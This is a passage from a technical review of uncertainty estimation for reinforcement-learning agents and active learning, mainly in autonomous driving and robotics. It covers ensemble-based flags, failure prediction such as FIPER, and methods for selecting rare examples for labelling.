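Hoel and colleagues attribute the high c_v before collisions to the random priors in their ensemble. A rare state appears in few mini-batches, so the networks don't learn to cancel their priors there, and their estimates disagree. If so, c_v can reveal edge cases inside the training distribution as well as situations outside it. This explanation is consistent with the collisions, but they did not compare c_v with how often each kind of state had occurred in training.

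In a test of unfamiliar situations, all the other vehicles drove at the same speed, which was raised in steps from 10 to 20 metres per second. Speeds above 12 were outside the training distribution. The agent used the fallback action in more episodes as the speed rose, and the threshold prevented most of the collisions. In one episode a car approached at 20 metres per second, and the agent's Q-values wrongly implied that it would get across first. As the agent neared the last point at which it could still stop, c_v passed 0.2 for every action and the agent braked.

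Because c_v divides by the mean, it can also wrongly flag an action when the mean is close to zero. If five networks value an action at 0.03, 0.01, −0.01, 0.02 and 0.00, the standard deviation is 0.014, the same as in the first example. But the mean is only 0.01, so c_v is 1.4 and the agent rejects an action on which its networks closely agree. If the mean is negative, c_v is negative too, and the agent can accept an action on which its networks disagree. For example, Q-values of −0.9, −0.2, −0.6, 0.1 and −0.4 give a c_v of −0.85, which is below the 0.2 threshold unless the programmer takes the absolute value. Either case could arise at this intersection, because an action with an even chance of a collision has a Q-value near zero. In their 2021 study, Hoel and colleagues used the variance of the Q-values instead, which avoids both problems.

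### Three surprises on a highway

*Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2020) applied the same rule to a 16-metre truck and trailer on a simulated three-lane, one-way highway. The truck drove at up to 25 metres per second among 25 cars, which aimed for speeds between 15 and 35 metres per second. Its fallback action was to stay in its lane and brake hard.

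After about four million training steps, c_v settled at around 0.01 with little spread, and the researchers set the threshold at 0.02, a tenth of the value at the intersection. The two agents had different rewards and random prior scales, both of which affect c_v. A developer therefore has to find a new threshold for each agent by running it in familiar conditions.

The researchers then put the trained agent in situations that were not in its training. When a vehicle came towards it on the one-way road, c_v rose above 0.2, ten times the threshold.

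In the second situation, a vehicle stood still 300 metres ahead in the truck's lane, and slower traffic blocked the lane beside it. A standard Q-network, trained for comparison, braked too late and hit the vehicle. The ensemble's Q-values were also highest for keeping speed at first, which would have led to a collision. But c_v passed the threshold as soon as the stationary vehicle came within the truck's 200-metre sensor range, and the truck braked hard. A truck that brakes at 4 metres per second squared from 25 metres per second needs 78 metres to stop, so the warning came nearly five seconds before the truck had to start braking.

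The margin was much smaller in the third situation. The truck had a slow vehicle ahead of it, and a car was approaching from behind in the next lane at 55 metres per second. The standard network changed lanes and caused a collision. The ensemble also gave changing lanes the highest Q-value, but with a c_v just above 0.025. The rule therefore excluded it, but with a threshold of 0.03 the truck would have changed lanes. Staying in lane and braking gently had a c_v of about 0.015, and the truck did that until the car had passed.

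These scenes show that the flag can work, but they give little evidence of how often it does. The researchers chose the scenes and switched the threshold off in the ordinary test episodes, so the study did not measure the rate of false flags. The fully trained ensemble also had no collisions in those episodes, so the study could not test whether the flag catches failures in familiar traffic.

### What each kind of uncertainty contributes

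The 2021 truck study used larger tests and measured both kinds of uncertainty. Hoel and colleagues trained ten networks that each predict a range of possible total rewards for every action. The epistemic estimate is the variance between the networks' averages, and the aleatoric estimate is the variance across the range after averaging the networks' predictions. If either estimate exceeds its limit, the truck stops before the intersection. If it can no longer stop in time, it carries out its chosen action, because braking late could leave it standing in the path of crossing traffic.

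For the main comparison, the simulator added a new car every two seconds on average. The cars did not brake for the truck, so its mistakes led to more collisions than they would in real traffic. Hoel and colleagues trained each type of agent five times with different random seeds and tested every agent on the same 1,000 episodes. The thresholds in the table are standard deviations, on a scale where a crossing earns +10 and a collision −10.

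| Agent | Collisions | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-network | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| New ensemble, no threshold | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| New ensemble, aleatoric threshold 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| New ensemble, aleatoric threshold 1.0 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| New ensemble, aleatoric threshold 1.5 and epistemic threshold 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

The new training method reduced collisions the most, from 4.0% to 0.9%, and took almost no extra time. The two thresholds together eliminated the remaining collisions but lengthened the average crossing by about half, from 32.0 to 48.9 seconds.

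Most of that delay came from the aleatoric threshold, which added 15.2 seconds. The epistemic threshold then eliminated the remaining collisions, which had occurred in 0.3% of test runs. It added another 1.7 seconds, about as much as crossing times varied between training runs. Tightening the aleatoric threshold alone also brought collisions to zero, but it raised the crossing time to 71.1 seconds. This is the best evidence in the three studies that an epistemic flag can pick out rare dangerous cases with little added delay, but it rests on only about fifteen collisions in 5,000 test runs.

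A threshold on epistemic uncertainty alone could not have flagged every collision, because some happen when the agent knowingly takes a risk. In one episode, a car turned off just before the intersection and the car behind it slowed down. The agent expected the second car to turn as well. It judged "go" to be the best action on average, despite a small probability of a collision, and the variance of its predicted rewards was 12.0. Further training would not remove that variance, because the agent cannot know where the other driver intends to go.

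In a separate test with sparse traffic and buildings close to the road, the risk-neutral version of the agent drove past the buildings at full speed and collided in 10.8% of episodes. Its predicted rewards for one of these collisions included a small chance of a bad outcome, so it had predicted the danger but did not slow down. Hoel and colleagues retrained the agent to maximise the average of the worse half of its predicted outcomes. It then slowed down near the buildings and collided in 0.1% of episodes, but its crossing time rose from 15.8 to 24.0 seconds.

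In a test of the epistemic flag alone, the truck started close to the intersection with a clear view, and the top speed of the crossing cars was raised from 15 to 25 metres per second. Collisions increased sharply with speed when no threshold was set. A strict enough threshold cut them almost to zero, but more episodes ended because the truck was still waiting at the 100-second limit. This result is acceptable if the vehicle can call for help, but poor if speeding cars are common and nobody retrains the agent.

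The size of the ensemble and the strength of the random priors made little difference to how well the agent drove in familiar traffic, but an agent with too few networks or weak priors often failed to flag the danger when it met fast cars. Good driving in ordinary tests therefore does not show that the uncertainty estimate is sound, and a developer has to test the flag separately on unfamiliar situations. The full method also took 96 hours to train on a desktop computer, compared with 12 for the standard network.

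Hoel and colleagues also recommend using the flags to direct further training. They suggest that an agent trained in a simulator could drive on real roads and flag unfamiliar situations, which developers could then add to the simulator. They tested neither idea; every experiment used the flags only to trigger a fallback action. The results therefore support the claim that uncertainty can find some neglected situations, but they do not show whether training on those situations improves the agent.

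Later driving research still uses disagreement within an ensemble to measure epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures how much the ensemble's members disagree about the range of possible rewards. One of its two versions compares only their estimates of the worst outcomes, so it does not flag situations where they disagree only about better outcomes.

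*DRARL* (2025) uses the agent's past experience instead of its Q-values. A network trained on the trajectories in the replay buffer generates many plausible next states. If the actual next state has a low probability among them, the method treats it as out of distribution. The method needs the replay buffer, so it would not work for someone who has only the trained agent.

### Detection outside driving

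Most tests of uncertainty estimates use the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which doesn't require setting a threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar state has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, so an estimate no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5. Suppose three familiar states have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and three unfamiliar ones have 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The unfamiliar state has the higher uncertainty in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89.

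An AUC doesn't give the rate of false flags or missed cases, so a detector can perform worse than its AUC suggests. If uncertainty follows a bell curve of the same width for familiar and unfamiliar states, an AUC of 0.8 means that a threshold that flags 5% of familiar states catches only about a third of unfamiliar ones.

*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) compared four uncertainty estimators on three standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link arm, and landing a spacecraft. Two, dropout and an ensemble, compare several predictions. The third, deep kernel learning, applies a Gaussian process to features that a neural network extracts from the state. The fourth, an evidential network, estimates how densely the training data cover the region around a state and treats that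 density as its count of observations.

In the unfamiliar condition, the researchers replaced every state with random noise. Deep kernel learning and the evidential network detected the noise very well, while dropout and the ensemble did poorly. Uncertainty about familiar states should also fall as an agent gains experience, but only the evidential network's estimate did.

The ensemble may have done worse here than in the driving studies because Charpentier and colleagues trained its networks separately without adding random priors. Hoel and colleagues had found that detection suffers when the priors are weak. Random noise is easy to detect for a method that measures distance from the training data. A closed motorway lane looks much more like an open one than noise does, so detecting noise is weak evidence that a method would flag a closed lane.

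Charpentier and colleagues also tested smaller changes, adding noise of varying strength to the states, the agent's actions or the environment's responses. The two better methods consistently gave higher uncertainty estimates when the states were noisy. Noisy actions were the hardest to detect. This makes sense for estimators based on the state, because a vehicle with faulty steering may pass through ordinary-looking states before an accident.

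*How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Bykovets, Metz and colleagues, 2022) used more realistic changes. Proximal policy optimization is a popular training method that updates a policy on data from its most recent version and then discards the data. An agent trained this way can forget early experience, so a state it met often at the start of training may be unfamiliar by the end.

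They trained agents on four simulated walking and swimming robots and four Atari games. For the robots, they created unfamiliar states by changing gravity, friction or body dimensions. For the games, they used scenes from advanced levels that the agents had never reached. These scenes are close to rare states in the sense used here, because they are a normal part of the game and a better player would encounter them.

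The ensembles' AUCs ranged from 0.17 to 0.98, depending on the task and on whether the researchers measured disagreement about the value of a state or about the action. The lowest came from a four-legged robot. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the ensemble was usually more uncertain under normal physics than under altered physics, so most of its flags would have been false. The highest came from a two-legged robot whose ensemble had hardly learned to walk, with an average reward of 129 compared with 2,959 for an ordinary agent. It did nearly the same thing in every normal episode, which made any change easy to detect.

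Bykovets and colleagues suspect that the ensembles failed because their members learned from shared data. This training method works best when a policy learns from its own recent actions, but each member learned partly from the other members' actions. The explanation would not apply to the driving agents, which used a method designed to learn from old data and data from other policies.

The most reliable estimator in the comparison was Masksembles, a single network in which a few fixed, partly overlapping sets of active units serve as the ensemble members. Its AUCs for disagreement about value ranged from 0.58 to 0.88, and agents using it earned between 79% and 94% of the ordinary agent's reward on the four robots. On Space Invaders, no method had an AUC above 0.60, so none could reliably tell the advanced levels from familiar play.

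The four-legged robot also shows how uncertainty can wrongly flag a common situation as rare. Each episode begins with the robot in the air, and uncertainty about value was high until it landed, even though every training episode had started this way and nothing the robot does in the air matters much.

### Unfamiliar situations and actual failures

A detector of unfamiliar states can be accurate and still predict accidents poorly, because an agent may cope well with a new state and may fail in one it has seen many times.

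Schmoeller Roza, Hadwiger and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Towards Safety Assurance of Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using a simulated warehouse vehicle that steers by camera. They trained the vehicle among one set of obstacles and tested it among obstacles of other colours and shapes. They also trained a separate network on 20,000 images from the original warehouse to compress and reconstruct each image. This network reproduced the familiar obstacles clearly but blurred the new ones, which raised the uncertainty measure, based on the probability the network assigns to an image.

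In about 70 episodes with new obstacles, uncertainty was high in some of the crashes and in very few of the episodes without a crash. False alarms were uncommon, but the measure missed other crashes. The researchers, from the Fraunhofer institute IKS and Siemens, did not calculate rates. They suggest that some of the missed crashes may have had nothing to do with the new obstacles, for example when the vehicle hit a wall. A measure based only on the image cannot detect that the agent has learned to handle a familiar object badly.

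The experiment also measured uncertainty at the final state of each episode, which in a crash is the moment of impact or just before it. The results therefore show a link between uncertainty and crashes, but not that a warning would have come in time to brake.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, measured both the errors and the timing of alarms from their system, FIPER. It monitors robots that learned by imitating human demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. FIPER raises an alarm only when two scores are high together. One is the RND error, which measures how unfamiliar the robot's observations are, and the other measures how uncertain the robot is about its next movements.

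For the second score, FIPER samples many plans from the policy for the same observation, 32 of them in two of the tasks. It divides the space around the robot into cells and calculates the entropy of where the plans would put the robot's hand. Suppose half the plans go left around an obstacle and half go right, with each half ending in a single cell. The variance is large, but the entropy is only 1 bit because the robot has two clear options. If all 32 plans end in different cells, the entropy is 5 bits, which suggests that the policy is uncertain about what to do.

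Bykovets and colleagues tested a simpler score, the entropy of the agent's averaged action probabilities, but its AUCs on Atari were between 0.45 and 0.53, no better than chance. They point out that entropy may be high because two actions are equally good. FIPER's version of the score stays low when there are a few distinct good options, and FIPER sums the scores over a window of recent steps to detect a lasting rise.

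Römer and colleagues set the thresholds using only successful runs, because causing failures on purpose could damage the robot. In the simplest version, they record each run's highest score. With 50 runs and a tolerance of 10% false alarms, the threshold is the fifth-highest of those 50 scores. A new successful run from the same conditions then has less than a 10% chance of exceeding it, whatever the distribution of the scores. The number of runs limits how strict this guarantee can be. They had ten runs for each of the two tasks on real robots. A new successful run has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding the highest of ten scores, so no finite threshold could guarantee a false alarm rate below 9%.

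The guarantee does not cover successes in unfamiliar conditions or indicate how many failures the system will catch. Strictly, it also requires separate runs for training the RND network and setting the threshold, but the researchers used the same runs for both.

They tested FIPER on five tasks, including sorting blocks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table. With thresholds that carry a guarantee and stay constant through each run, it caught 59% of failures and raised a false alarm in 13% of successful runs. They preferred thresholds that change during a run and carry no guarantee. With these, FIPER caught 91% of failures but raised a false alarm in 35% of successful runs. The alarms for real failures came on average after 30% of the maximum time for the task, which would often leave time to step in.

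The results behind these averages vary widely between tasks. In block sorting, FIPER missed a quarter of the failures and flagged 43% of the successes. In chair pushing, it caught every failure and flagged 7% of the successes, but that result comes from only twenty test runs.

The chair task also accounts for most of the benefit of combining the two scores. Adding RND to the entropy score reduced false alarms from 40% to 7% in the chair task, but by at most three percentage points in the three simulated tasks, which had between 300 and 800 test runs each. Averaged over all five tasks, RND alone caught 89% of failures and flagged 55% of successes, while the entropy score alone caught 92% of failures and flagged 44% of successes. The evidence that a robot's indecision predicts failure is therefore stronger than the evidence that measuring unfamiliarity as well makes the prediction much better.

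The less often a robot fails, the larger the share of alarms that are false. The sorting robot failed in about 35% of its test runs, and roughly half of its alarms were false. If a robot fails once in a hundred runs and FIPER performs at its average rates, a thousand runs contain ten failures. FIPER would flag nine of them along with about 350 successes, so 97% of its alarms would be false. Driving has the same problem. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), the most uncertain tenth of episodes failed 14.8 times as often as the least uncertain tenth, but 85% of the most uncertain tenth still ended without a failure.

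How much this matters depends on what happens after a flag. In this example, a robot that stopped at every alarm would interrupt more than a third of its runs. A developer looking for training cases, however, could examine only the flagged runs, about 360 of the thousand, and would find nine of the ten failures among them.

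## Choosing which examples to label or add to a training set

Self-driving cars record far more than people can check and label, so developers have to choose what to add to a training set. In active learning, the model being trained makes this choice. Most of the evidence on active learning comes from supervised learning, where a model learns from existing examples labeled with the right answer, such as camera images with a box drawn around every pedestrian.

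### The loop and its scoring rules

Active learning starts with a small labelled set and a large unlabelled pool. The developer trains a model on the labelled set, uses it to score every example in the pool, and sends the highest-scoring examples to people for labelling. The developer then adds these to the labelled set, retrains the model, and repeats the process until the labelling budget runs out. In research, the labels usually already exist, and researchers hide each one until the method selects that example. Researchers usually test a scoring rule by checking whether it produces a better model than picking the same number of examples at random.

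*Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling* (Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier, 2019) lists three common scoring rules: entropy, least confidence and margin. Least confidence is one minus the probability of the most likely class. The margin rule selects the example with the smallest gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes.

Suppose a detector gives one object a 50% chance of being a cyclist and a 50% chance of being a pedestrian. It gives a second object a 40% chance of being a cyclist, 30% a pedestrian and 30% a motorcyclist. The margin rule picks the first object because the gap between its top two probabilities is zero. The other two rules pick the second because its entropy is higher (1.57 bits against 1 bit) and its top probability is lower (40% against 50%). When there are only two classes, all three rules rank examples in the same order.

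None of the three rules distinguishes epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose a model predicts whether a pedestrian at the kerb will step out, based on how often similar pedestrians did. It predicts 50% after seeing one who stepped out and one who waited, and also after seeing ten of each. The entropy is 1 bit in both cases, but another label would change the prediction much more in the first.

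Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose scoring only the epistemic uncertainty. For each answer, they calculate two numbers for every possible model: how well it fits the data compared with the best-fitting model, and how strongly it favours that answer. The smaller number is the model's support for the answer, and the answer's overall support is the highest that any model gives it. Epistemic uncertainty is the overall support for the weaker of the two answers. It is 0.62 after one pedestrian of each kind, 0.33 after ten and 0.14 after a hundred. With an ensemble, developers can instead use mutual information, the measure of disagreement described earlier.

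### Near-duplicates

These rules score each example separately, so near-copies get nearly the same score. A pedestrian who is hard to see in one video frame is usually hard to see in the next, and ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second could fill 300 places in a batch with the same person. Retraining the model after every label would probably lower the scores of the remaining frames. But according to *Streamlining the Development of Active Learning Methods in Real-World Object Detection* (Kassem Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues, 2025), training a single detector on driving data can take up to 282 GPU hours. Developers therefore label thousands of images between training runs.

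One remedy is to reward diversity within the batch. *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system at NVIDIA that can multiply each image's uncertainty by its distance from the nearest image already chosen. The distance is between the features that a neural network extracts from the two images. Suppose the next frame of a chosen video has an uncertainty of 0.88 and a distance of 0.05, and an image from another street has 0.60 and 0.80. The products are 0.044 and 0.48, so the system picks the image from the other street. A simpler method, core-set selection, uses only the distance.

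Haussmann and colleagues compared these methods using average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is high when a detector finds most objects and makes few false detections. With batches of 10,000 images, the detector scored 69.7 with random selection, 70.4 with the most uncertain images, and 71.3 with the best diverse selection. The benefit of diverse selection depended on how they measured distance, and one variant led to a score of 70.2, slightly less than picking by uncertainty alone.

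### Object detection at NVIDIA

In their larger experiments, Haussmann and colleagues trained six detectors on 100,000 random images and used them to choose 200,000 more from a pool of about 750,000. Random selection gave an average precision of 73.4. Scoring each image by the mutual information at its most uncertain spot gave 75.3, while Monte Carlo dropout gave 72.0. Adding up the entropy of every detected object gave the highest score, 75.7. However, that rule favours crowded images, and its selection contained 7.1 million objects to label, compared with 4.8 million for mutual information and 3.7 million for random selection. Comparing methods at equal numbers of images therefore overstates the benefit when labellers are paid per object.

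Active learning's advantage over random selection shrank as the pool ran out. After one round, active learning scored 70.9 and random selection 67.7. After three rounds, when active learning had used 700,000 of the 850,000 images, the scores were 69.5 and 69.2. When the researchers let the method choose images that were already labelled, so that difficult ones appeared several times in training, it scored 73.2 with only 402,000 different images, compared with 69.0 for training once on the full dataset. For bicycles alone, the scores were 65.3 and 55.6, while the score for cars hardly changed. Some of the benefit therefore came from showing the model difficult images more often, which requires no extra labelling.

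Haussmann and colleagues also tested the system on a practical problem, detecting pedestrians and cyclists at night. Their training set had few such images. An ensemble of eight detectors chose 19,000 images from two million taken at night, and human experts chose another 19,000. The ensemble's choices raised average precision for bicycles by 5.9 points, and the experts' choices raised it by 1.4. But the test images came from both selections, so many resembled the images the ensemble had picked for training. On test images from the experts' selection alone, the gains were 3.2 points for the ensemble's choices and 2.3 for the experts'. That test favours the experts because its images resemble the ones they picked for training, so the true difference probably lies between the two results.

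*ALBench* (2022) argues that active learning could help more with raw recordings than with academic datasets, whose creators have already removed much of the noise and repetition. The night-time pool was raw in this sense, but Haussmann and colleagues did not compare their selection from it with a random selection.

### Rare objects and hard objects

A distant car behind a hedge is hard to detect but can be common, like the hidden side road described earlier. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) links hard objects to aleatoric uncertainty and rare ones to epistemic uncertainty. The Waymo researchers wanted to find rare vehicles, such as flatbed trailers, that carry the same label as ordinary cars.

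The first method estimates how common an object's features are. The detector describes each object with a long list of numbers, which the researchers compress to ten. They then train a normalizing flow, a reversible network that transforms the compressed lists to follow a standard bell curve. An object's density is the height of the bell curve at its transformed position, corrected for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space there.

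Suppose length were the only feature, and the network subtracted 5 metres and divided by 2. A 5-metre car would be at the centre of the bell curve, with a density of 0.20. An 11-metre truck would be three standard deviations away, with a density of 0.002. The rareness score is the negative logarithm of the density, so it is 1.6 for the car and 6.1 for the truck.

The second method starts with how much five detectors disagree about whether an object is there. It then discards hard objects (those more than 50 metres away or with 200 or fewer points from the car's laser scanner). A third method applies the same filter to the density scores.

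Jiang and colleagues tested the methods on the Waymo Open Dataset, which contains 1,150 driving scenes of 20 seconds each. They kept the labels for 10% of the training scenes and hid the rest. Each method could then select 1,268 tracks to be labelled, about 3% of the tracks still unlabelled. A track is one object followed through a scene, and labelling costs depend mostly on the number of tracks. The researchers used vehicles longer than 7 metres, about 4% of the total, as a stand-in for rare ones.

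| Selection method | Share of large vehicles among the 1,268 tracks |
|---|---|
| Random | 2.6% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 13.7% |
| Ensemble disagreement, hard objects removed | 24.6% |
| Density | 30.6% |
| Density, hard objects removed | 31.9% |

Selecting by ensemble disagreement found five times as many large vehicles as random selection, so disagreement contains information about rarity. Filtering out the hard objects nearly doubled that number but made little difference to the density method, which had apparently excluded most of them already.

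The study's best-known result is a 31% improvement on large vehicles. Average precision rose from 43.6 to 57.1, close to the 60.2 of a detector trained on every label. For both the baseline and the improved detector, a separate, more powerful model filled in the labels that people had not provided. But the baseline had no human labels beyond the original 10%, so the 31% combines the effects of labelling 1,268 more tracks and of choosing them well. With 6% of the remaining tracks labelled, the method matched the fully labelled detector on both large and ordinary vehicles.

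A test on pedestrians gives a more direct comparison with random selection. With another 10% of the tracks labelled, average precision on the rarest 5% of pedestrians was 3.8 for random selection and 6.0 for the density method with the filter. A detector trained on every label reached only 11.1, so detection of these pedestrians remained poor even with complete labelling. The researchers also used the density model to define which pedestrians were rare, which may favour a method that selects by density.

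They also tried using the true labels to select objects that the detector got wrong, but this favoured difficult objects and did not improve the detector. Selecting by predicted size helped with large vehicles but gave lower performance overall, probably because it missed objects that were rare in other ways. Some of the rarest objects in the dataset were labelling errors, so people have to check what the density method finds.

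### Finding rare scenes from descriptions

A detector can only judge rarity by the features it has learned. *VLMine* (Ye, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a vision-language model, which was trained on far more varied images than any driving dataset contains. The model describes unusual road users in each camera image, and a language model reduces the description to keywords such as "construction truck". The method then counts how often each keyword occurs in the whole pool.

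An image's novelty score depends on its least common keyword. If "car" appears in 9,000 images and "construction truck" in 12, an image with both is scored using the count of 12. Averaging the two counts would make the image look common despite the rare truck. Ye and colleagues did not ask the model directly whether an image was unusual, because something unusual on the internet may be common in a particular city's traffic.

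Ye and colleagues followed the Waymo design, with 10% of the scenes labelled and a budget to label 3% of the rest. For vehicles at least 8 metres long, the keyword method reached an average precision of 38.0, compared with 27.1 for an ensemble. For pedestrians no taller than 1.4 metres, the scores were 18.7 and 15.2. The ensemble was slightly ahead for pedestrians under 1.2 metres, 10.4 to 9.6, and for pedestrians in general, 66.4 to 65.2. Ye and colleagues call their ensemble baseline "D-REM", but the original Waymo paper uses that name for the density method. Their result is therefore evidence that keywords work better than ensemble disagreement, but not that they work better than density.

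The ensemble gave high scores to difficult but ordinary vehicles, whereas the keywords also picked out uncommon vehicles of normal size, such as a small dump truck. Ye and colleagues combined the two signals by first choosing every image for which no other image scored at least as high on both signals and higher on one. They then removed these images and repeated the step. This raised the score to 21.6 for pedestrians up to 1.4 metres tall and to 39.3 for long vehicles.

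The vision-language model made mistakes, such as describing a yellow wall as a yellow truck. Some mistakes do little harm, because the model tends to produce unusual keywords for objects that are hard to describe, even when those keywords are wrong.

### Choosing clips for a driving planner

End-to-end driving models plan a path directly from sensor data. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained one on 1,000 ten-second clips and compared ways of choosing more clips from a pool of 31,539. They scored the planner out of 100 by combining nine measures, including collisions, staying on the road and comfort. Their uncertainty rule chose the clips where the planner spread its probability most evenly over 16,384 possible paths.

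| Clips added | Random | Uncertainty (entropy) | Core-set | MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 72.8 | 70.8 | 76.3 | 77.4 |
| 1,000 | 75.8 | 71.1 | 80.5 | 81.7 |
| 4,000 | 80.4 | 73.5 | 83.6 | 84.3 |

The planner scored 72.0 before any clips were added, so adding the 1,000 most uncertain clips made it slightly worse. On a smaller dataset, whose creators had already selected difficult scenes, selecting by uncertainty was only 0.9 points behind random selection after 1,600 clips. Selecting by uncertainty may do less harm when most of the pool is useful.

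Like entropy over actions, entropy over paths can be high simply because several options are equally good. The rule also did nothing to avoid choosing near-duplicate clips. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using a planner's entropy to choose clips, but it did not test disagreement within an ensemble.

MOSAIC, the researchers' own method, estimates how much each kind of clip improves the planner. They divided the pool by city, ran small training experiments with clips from each, and fitted the curve a(1 − e^(−n/τ)) to the improvement after n clips. The parameter a is the maximum improvement from a city's clips, and τ determines how quickly the improvement levels off. MOSAIC then adds clips one at a time from whichever city has the largest predicted further gain.

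Suppose city A has a = 4 and τ = 200, and city B has a = 10 and τ = 2,000. The first clip from A adds about 0.02 points and the first from B about 0.005, so MOSAIC starts with A. After about 277 clips, another clip from A also adds only 0.005 points, and MOSAIC begins to take clips from B as well. In the experiment, MOSAIC started with Boston and Singapore, later took mostly Pittsburgh clips, and left Las Vegas until last. It needed less than a fifth as many clips as random selection to reach the same score, not counting the clips and computation used for the small experiments.

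A version that added the clips on which the planner performed worst did about as well as MOSAIC up to 800 clips, then fell behind. Waymo, by contrast, found that selecting by error does not help. The results may differ because planning mistakes are easier to correct with more data than failures to see a hidden car.

Other work on end-to-end driving also selects data without measuring uncertainty. In *Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) choose clips in which the planner's internal features for the road and other road users change most from frame to frame. Their planner performed almost as well when trained on 30% of the 700 training scenes as when trained on all of them.

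### Examples that a model cannot learn

In *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021), Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues tested eight active learning methods on visual question answering, where a model answers written questions about images. They used five models and four datasets, with pools of 4,000 to 900,000 questions. The methods included entropy, disagreement measured with dropout, and core-set selection. None reliably beat random selection, and some did worse.

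To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on all the data and recorded the probability it gave each correct answer during training. For 25% to 30% of the examples, the probability started low and stayed low. They inspected 100 of these examples from each of the two largest datasets, and all belonged to a few recognisable groups, which they call collective outliers. Some questions required reading text in the image or knowing facts that the image did not show. Others had several acceptable answers, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held many things.

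The active learning methods first chose examples that the models could not learn from. The uncertainty rules gave these examples high scores because the models were unsure about them, and core-set selection chose them because they differed from the rest of the data. Labelling them did not reduce the uncertainty, so the methods kept choosing more. An agent that explores for novelty can similarly keep seeking out random noise.

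When the researchers removed the hardest-to-learn half of the pool, active learning needed only a half to a third as many labels as random selection to reach the same accuracy. Removing a quarter or a tenth helped less. This is good evidence that these outliers made active learning perform poorly, but developers cannot directly use the same fix, because finding the outliers required labels for the whole pool. In one of the datasets, training on all the data instead of half also improved accuracy by only two percentage points, which left little room for any selection method to do well.

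Waymo's filter for hard objects addresses the same problem using information available before labelling. A developer can count laser points without knowing what an object is, but there is no equally simple way to tell whether a question requires outside knowledge.

### Data far from the training set

Selection by uncertainty may also fail when the whole pool is unfamiliar. In *When Active Learning Fails*, Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict properties of materials, such as the energy of forming a compound from its elements. The models were initially trained without any compounds containing fluorine or, in a separate experiment, iron, and then chose which of the excluded compounds to learn from. One of the uncertainty estimates came from an ensemble of five networks.

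Fluorine was much more unfamiliar to the models than iron. When predicting formation energy, a model trained without fluorine had 30 times as much error on fluorine compounds as on familiar compounds. For a model trained without iron, the error on iron compounds was less than twice that on familiar ones. With fluorine, random selection matched or beat every uncertainty method until the researchers had added a fifth of the available compounds. When the models predicted the band gap instead, no uncertainty method beat random selection on fluorine. With iron, the ensemble was slightly better than random selection on average, but the difference was within the variation between runs.

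Calibration, which adjusts uncertainty estimates to match the size of a model's typical errors, did not solve the problem. One method multiplied every estimate by the same factor, which left their order unchanged, so the model chose the same examples. The other could change the order, but it was based on errors on familiar compounds, which were a poor guide to errors on unfamiliar ones.

An ensemble's uncertainty may therefore show that a pool is unfamiliar without showing which examples in it would be most useful. This suggests labelling a random sample first when a driving system enters a country with different road signs, then using uncertainty to choose examples once the model has learned the basics. No driving study described here has tested that approach.

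### Where uncertainty sampling works

Uncertainty sampling has had its best results on small tables of data with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Lu, Li and Lin (2023), in *Re-Benchmarking Pool-Based Active Learning for Binary Classification*, compared 17 selection strategies on 26 such datasets. They started each experiment with 20 labelled examples and measured average accuracy as the number of labels grew. Simple uncertainty sampling had the highest average on 18 of the datasets, where it beat random selection by 0.02 to 3 percentage points. Ten of the 17 strategies, many of them more complicated, had no significant advantage over random selection on most datasets.

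These conditions suit uncertainty sampling. The usual procedure adds one label at a time and retrains the model after each, so near-duplicates are less of a problem. The starting set and the pool also come from the same source, unlike with the fluorine compounds.

The result also depends on using the same kind of model to choose the examples and to learn from them. Lu and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries between classes. When a simpler model with straight boundaries chose the examples, it picked those near its boundary, which the final model might already classify easily. On one dataset, this reduced average accuracy to 80.5%, compared with 89.3% when examples were chosen at random. The same could happen to a company that selects driving data with one generation of its software and uses it to train the next.

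### Average performance and rare cases

Karamcheti et al. and Lu et al. measured accuracy on test data with roughly the same mix of examples as the pool. A random sample also has that mix, which makes it hard to beat on average. Rare cases barely affect the results of such a test. In the Waymo study, large vehicles made up about 4% of all vehicles, so a 13.5-point improvement on them would raise a simple average over all vehicles by only about half a point. A selection method can therefore score no better than random selection even if it is much better at finding rare cases.

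To detect that benefit, developers need a separate test set of rare cases, chosen without the scoring rule they are testing. Choosing the cases by vehicle length meets this condition, although it captures only one kind of rarity. The night-time images chosen by NVIDIA's ensemble and the rare pedestrians identified by Waymo's density model do not meet it, so those two results may overstate the benefit.

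## Rewarding an agent for visiting uncertain states

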